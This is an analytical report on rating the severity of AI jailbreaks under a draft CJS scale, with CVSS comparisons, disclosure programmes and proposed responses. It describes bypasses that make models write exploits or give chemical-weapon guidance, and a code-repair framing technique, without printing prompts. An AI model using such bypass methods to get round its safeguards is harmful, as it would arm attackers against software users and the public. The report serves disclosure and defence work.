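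Two rules limit the arithmetic. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the provisional level is a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- A single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no quick way to block the technique.
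- The technique is much more dangerous in combination with other known bypasses.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the draft's worked examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless database-attack example of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

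### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the rating depends on the date. This flaw in Log4j, a free logging component in many Java programs, let attackers run their own code on a server. It became public in the second week of December 2021.

In Anthropic's example, someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the capability gain is large and the bypass is serious. Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so the same answer from the model provides no capability gain and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

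With React2Shell, for example, the severity rating would have started to fall within days, once attackers could copy a public exploit. A model that adapted the exploit to a particular target might still have saved them time. A rating therefore needs an exact date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

Similarly, by September 2026, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit building, so a bypass that unlocked only this level of skill in Fable would have scored lower than in June. The public would have been no safer, because attackers no longer needed the bypass.

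### Scoring an invented bypass

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a well-protected model write exploits for one common type of memory flaw. The model can then exploit 40 percent of the test flaws, compared with 10 percent for the best free model. The researcher spent two months finding the technique, needs up to ten tries for each exploit and has told only the developer.

| Axis | Relevant facts | Likely score |
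|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | A 30-point improvement at a task that can take experts days | Fairly high, but lower if an expert has to pick out the exploits that work |
| Breadth | One type of flaw, found in many programs | Low, but above zero |
| Ease of weaponization | The model writes the exploit, but the user needs patience and skill at prompting | Low to middling |
| Discoverability | Two months of specialist work, reported in confidence | Zero |

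The total would fall well short of the critical level, which is for the highest combined scores. But the total could rise quickly. If someone posted the technique on a forum, discoverability would go from zero to the full score. If they also posted a program that handled the retries, ease of weaponization would rise too.

If someone released a free model that could exploit the same 40 percent of flaws as cheaply and reliably, capability gain would drop to zero and the bypass would become CJS-0, even if thousands of people knew about it. If one of the exploits instead turned out to work against an unknown flaw in software that most large companies use, the assessor could raise the level without changing any of the four scores.

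### What critics of CVSS learned

These scales are modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. React2Shell's 10.0 is a CVSS score. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains that the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) owns the system, which is now in version 4.0.

CVSS gave software makers, security teams and regulators a common way to describe the severity of software flaws. Problems arose when organisations used it to decide what to fix first. Many relied on the basic score, which describes how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Optional parts of CVSS cover some of this information. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was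 no better than choosing them at random.

Severity labels also become less useful as the number of serious flaws grows. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws rated high or critical in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. That is about 43 a day, and a team that could fix only ten would need another way to choose among them.

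Security specialists developed three additions to CVSS:

| Tool | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list | Flaws that attackers are confirmed to be using | A flaw joins the list only after an attack |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days | It doesn't know how important the affected machine is |
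| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | A series of questions that leads to a decision about what to do | The data needed to answer the questions are often incomplete |

Resilient Cyber reports that EPSS can reduce an organisation's risk as much as CVSS-based methods do, with one-eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS with SSVC as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

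The CJS scale avoids part of the problem because it considers existing tools and how easily attackers could get the technique, but none of its axes covers whether anyone has used the bypass in an attack. An assessor could raise a bypass's level because of an attack, but Anthropic's draft doesn't list this among its example reasons for raising a level. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in bypass techniques and that Russian cybercriminals have used them for hacking.

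AI developers are well placed to fill this gap. A software maker often can't see how people use its product, but conversations with a hosted model pass through the developer's own systems. When someone reports a bypass, staff can search stored conversations for earlier uses of the same technique. A confirmed attack could then automatically raise the priority of the fix, as the list of exploited vulnerabilities does for software.

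Resilient Cyber points out that the same bypass is much less dangerous in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can control a company's live systems. The developer may not know what a customer has connected to the model, so the customer would have to assess how the setting affects severity. Resilient Cyber expects most customers won't, because most never did so for CVSS.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal and other scales

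In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for AI jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system covers capability gains, scope and how easy a bypass is to deploy. These criteria are close to Anthropic's. Scope corresponds to breadth, and ease of deployment overlaps with ease of weaponization and perhaps discoverability.

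An industry body is now proposing a severity scale, whereas an earlier one came from a single company and its partners. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all belong to the industry body, so competitors could report bypasses in the same terms. That would help governments compare companies, but the developers would still control the scale.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an organisation with wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software security risks. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers bypasses and other problems, such as poisoned training data. The founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, NIST and the National Security Agency, as well as Resilient Cyber's author, who therefore has some stake in the recommendation.

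0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another scale, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). It gives higher scores to techniques that work on more models and more companies' products, that people can easily redirect to other subjects, and that produce better answers. The three systems measure different things:

| | CVSS | CJS | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A software flaw | A bypass of cyber safeguards | A bypass on any subject |
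| Range | 0–10 | 0–4 | 0–10 |
| Comparison with existing tools | No | Yes | No |
| Evidence of real attacks | Optional | No separate axis | No |

A bypass that gets ten companies' models to explain an attack already described in textbooks could rate highly on JEF because it works so widely, but it would rate zero on CJS because the attacker gains nothing. The JEF rating is more useful to someone studying how safeguards fail, since it draws attention to a weakness the models share. A government worried about an attack next week should pay more attention to the CJS rating.

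### How adding scores can mislead

In a severity scale that adds scores, four points for capability gain count as much as four points spread across several axes. A narrow, laborious and secret technique that once revealed an unknown flaw in most of the world's web servers could therefore start at the same severity level as a well-known trick that makes routine attacks slightly easier.

Anthropic anticipates this problem, since the first reason it gives for raising a level is a dangerous single output. But the assessor still decides whether to raise the level, even in the worst cases. A firmer rule would rate any bypass with the top score for capability gain CJS-3 or higher. Multiplying the scores would be worse than adding them, because any bypass that scored zero for discoverability would then score zero overall.

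The zero-gain rule creates a different problem, because a one-point disagreement between assessors could move a bypass most of the way up the scale. Suppose a technique is public, works on every type of attack and takes no skill. If one assessor gives it 0 out of 4 for capability gain, it is CJS-0, but if another gives it 1, its total is only three points below the maximum.

That disagreement is likely when a report contains only an easy example, as Amazon's did. Amazon's bypass would probably have been rated CJS-0 based on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Assessors should try a technique on harder tasks before rating it CJS-0, because that rating ends the scoring before they have to consider breadth.

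The definition of capability gain also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping beginners. This makes sense for rare and sophisticated attacks, but a bypass that lets 10,000 beginners do what previously only professionals could might cause more harm in total. In Mitchell's account of the framework, a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires, which partly addresses this concern. An assessor still has to decide how much weight to give the number of people a bypass helps.

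### Whether two graders would agree

Anthropic's draft reports no test of whether independent graders reach the same overall level. If two graders had an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each axis, independently of the other axes, they would agree on all four only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). They would agree on the overall level more often, because different axis scores can add up to the same total or to totals in the same band.

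Discoverability may be the hardest axis to score consistently. The draft gives the full score to a technique that is very easy to find and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, but some techniques meet both descriptions. For example, Amazon's researchers asked Fable to repair code, which any programmer might do, and reported the result privately. Two graders could both follow the text, yet one could give that technique the full score and the other zero. The scale would be clearer if it measured only how likely an attacker is to get the technique in the next month, whatever the original finder does.

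Graders also need to agree on which tools to compare the bypass with. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question that might need common industry practices. A shared list of reference models, updated every month or two, would remove much of the disagreement.

Graders can disagree even about whether a bypass worked. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) found no consensus on how to decide this. Some researchers used human reviewers, and others asked an AI model. The problem remained in 2026, when Franco's five AI judges disagreed widely about which answers were harmful. A simple test of the CJS scale would be to give the same 50 reports to several graders from different organisations and publish how often they chose the same level.

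### Developers grading their own failures

Developers have practical reasons to grade reports themselves. They can run a reported technique with individual safeguards switched off, see how the classifiers scored each request and start work on a fix the same day. They can also avoid sending dangerous answers to more people than necessary. An outside grader would need much of the same access, and an attacker could steal any additional copy of a working bypass.

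Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers also have a reason to choose low ratings, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. FAR.AI found that companies listen to its reports but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own deadlines and don't promise to act. It would probably gain work if outside grading became normal, but its experience is still useful evidence, because an independent researcher would usually have less influence than FAR.AI does.

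Earlier cases show why self-grading causes suspicion even when the developer has a good argument. When Anthropic rejected all of Trajectory Labs' candidate breaks, its reasoning about the classifiers was defensible, but it was making the final decision in a test of its own product.

The rule against lowering a CJS level gives only partial protection, because a developer that wants a lower rating can give lower scores on the axes instead of reducing the total. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing the grading rules and letting finders appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and it would include the case in published statistics. The developer could still act quickly, and outsiders could see whether it regularly rated its own failures too low.

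OpenAI also said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes as modelled on the US regulator of brokers and investment firms. That regulator is private but answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies plan to create theirs without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Such a body could stop each company from grading only its own failures, but the members might still share an interest in low ratings.

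### Reporting a bypass to the developer

A rating system depends on people reporting what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the main options as they stood in August 2026. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

| Developer and subject | How to report a bypass | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws | No secrecy agreement and no payment; finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
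| Anthropic, CBRN | Bounty programme, by application | Secrecy agreement that covers even bypasses Anthropic has fixed |
| OpenAI, CBRN | Bounty programme, by application | Secrecy agreement that covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback and legal forms inside the product | No way to describe the technique properly, and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | Safety email address | No guarantee of a reply |

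Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude bypasses from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal bypass, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated email in response.

Google says that fixing bypasses takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of bypasses. Recent experience gives each side some support. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, but the UK AI Security Institute kept finding new bypasses of GPT-5.6 after OpenAI fixed the old ones. Even if the underlying weakness takes years to fix, a company needs to know which techniques to block now.

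Fear of lawsuits may be another reason for silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help people sue a developer for negligence. Their warning doesn't show that any company ignored a report for that reason. But a law that protected developers who handle reports promptly and in good faith would remove this incentive to stay silent.

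Anthropic's programmes have become more open over time. Its bounty for universal bypasses was initially by invitation only. It now accepts applications on a rolling basis, according to the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but still requires a secrecy agreement. The cyber programme, which Anthropic set up after the Fable 5 suspension, is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the risk from biological and chemical weapons is hardly smaller than the risk from cyber misuse.

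The secrecy agreements help keep criminals from using a bypass before the developer can block it. That justifies a delay of weeks or months, but these agreements have no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say the agreements prevent finders from telling governments and leave it unclear whether a finder may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Under the CJS scale, confidentiality can also lower a bypass's discoverability score, so a developer that requires secrecy may get a better rating.

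A weakness of the open cyber programme is that it doesn't pay researchers. Anthropic offers rewards for ordinary flaws in its own systems, but a researcher who spends two months on a cyber bypass of Fable 5 gets only credit. Anthropic has warned that, without well-paid ways to report bypasses, some people may sell them on the black market.

People who find bypasses also face legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and the legal protections that companies offer security researchers may not cover it. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) offers legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research. It warns that without such protection and a proper reporting system, many researchers report nothing or tell only one of the affected companies.

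### An independent clearing house

Software security dealt with a similar problem decades ago. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of flaws, contacted the affected companies and helped arrange when to publish the flaws. People who found flaws traditionally kept them private for a few months while the companies prepared a fix, but no single company could keep a flaw secret forever.

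In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a similar centre for AI and a standard form for reports. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would do more. For each bypass it would:

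1. Check who the finder is and accept the report.
2. Grade it against a common standard, with help from specialists.
3. Tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for the fix.
4. Pay the finder from a fund supplied by the developers, allow publication and release statistics on how long fixes take.

Notifying all affected developers at once would be a large improvement for techniques that work on several companies' models. At present, the first developer to receive a report could block the technique while its competitors remain exposed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about bypasses, but a report to a company outside the Forum might never reach them. A single grader could also measure the capability gain from all the affected models together.

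The comparison with software has limits. Publishing a software flaw prompts users to install the patch, but a developer can change the safeguards on a hosted model for everyone without users having to do anything. Publishing a bypass is therefore more useful for holding the developer to account and teaching other developers how to defend their models. For an open-weight model, delaying publication hardly helps, because the developer can't update the copies people already have.

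A clearing house would also be a target for theft by governments and criminals, because it would hold working bypasses for the most dangerous subjects. It could reduce this risk by deleting the complete prompts and answers once developers had fixed the problem, and keeping only general descriptions of the techniques. If it depended on developers for funding, it might hesitate to give them bad ratings. Charging every member a fixed fee, whatever its ratings, would help.

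### Which ratings should lead to which response

Anthropic presents the CJS scale as a common language for developers and governments, and leaves open what they should do at each level. A reasonable set of responses would be:

| Level | Fix | Who to tell | Restrict or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, but test the technique on harder tasks | The finder | No |
| CJS-1 | In the next routine update, if it hardly affects honest users | The finder | No |
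| CJS-2 | Within weeks | Other affected developers | No |
| CJS-3 | Within days | Government and other affected developers | Restrict the affected skill if the fix is late |
| CJS-4 | Immediately | The same, within hours | Restrict the skill at once; withdraw the model if that fails |

Blocking a low-rated bypass can do more harm than good. For example, the extra false positives from the classifier that ended the Fable 5 dispute would be hard to justify for a technique that gives attackers nothing new. For more serious bypasses, the developer can usually start with a broad block that also stops legitimate requests, then replace it with a more precise one.

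Withdrawal should be rare, because developers have less drastic options. In an emergency, Anthropic could send every request that looked related to cybersecurity to its weaker fallback model and leave the rest of the service running. This would fail if the bypass disguised an attack as something else, such as a chemistry lesson or a poem. If the developer had no other way to detect such requests, and the bypass unlocked expert-level attacks, it would have good reason to take the whole model offline until it found one.

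If a bypass could help someone attack essential services, governments need warning before a fix is ready, because they may have to protect those services in the meantime. Governments also need to say what they will do with the information. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating advanced AI capabilities but is not releasing it publicly. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the government would respond to a CJS-3 bypass with a phone call or another export order.

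The commitments so far are mostly about sharing information. According to Quartz, Anthropic promised designated government partners more early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Neither that promise nor the agreement that ended the export controls is known to specify a severity rating at which Anthropic would withdraw a model or the government would order it to do so.

The companies' wider safety frameworks have a similar gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. A company could clarify who decides by naming a person, and a deputy, with the power to restrict a model at any hour. In June, Anthropic had about 90 minutes, according to its own side, which is too little time to work out who is in charge.
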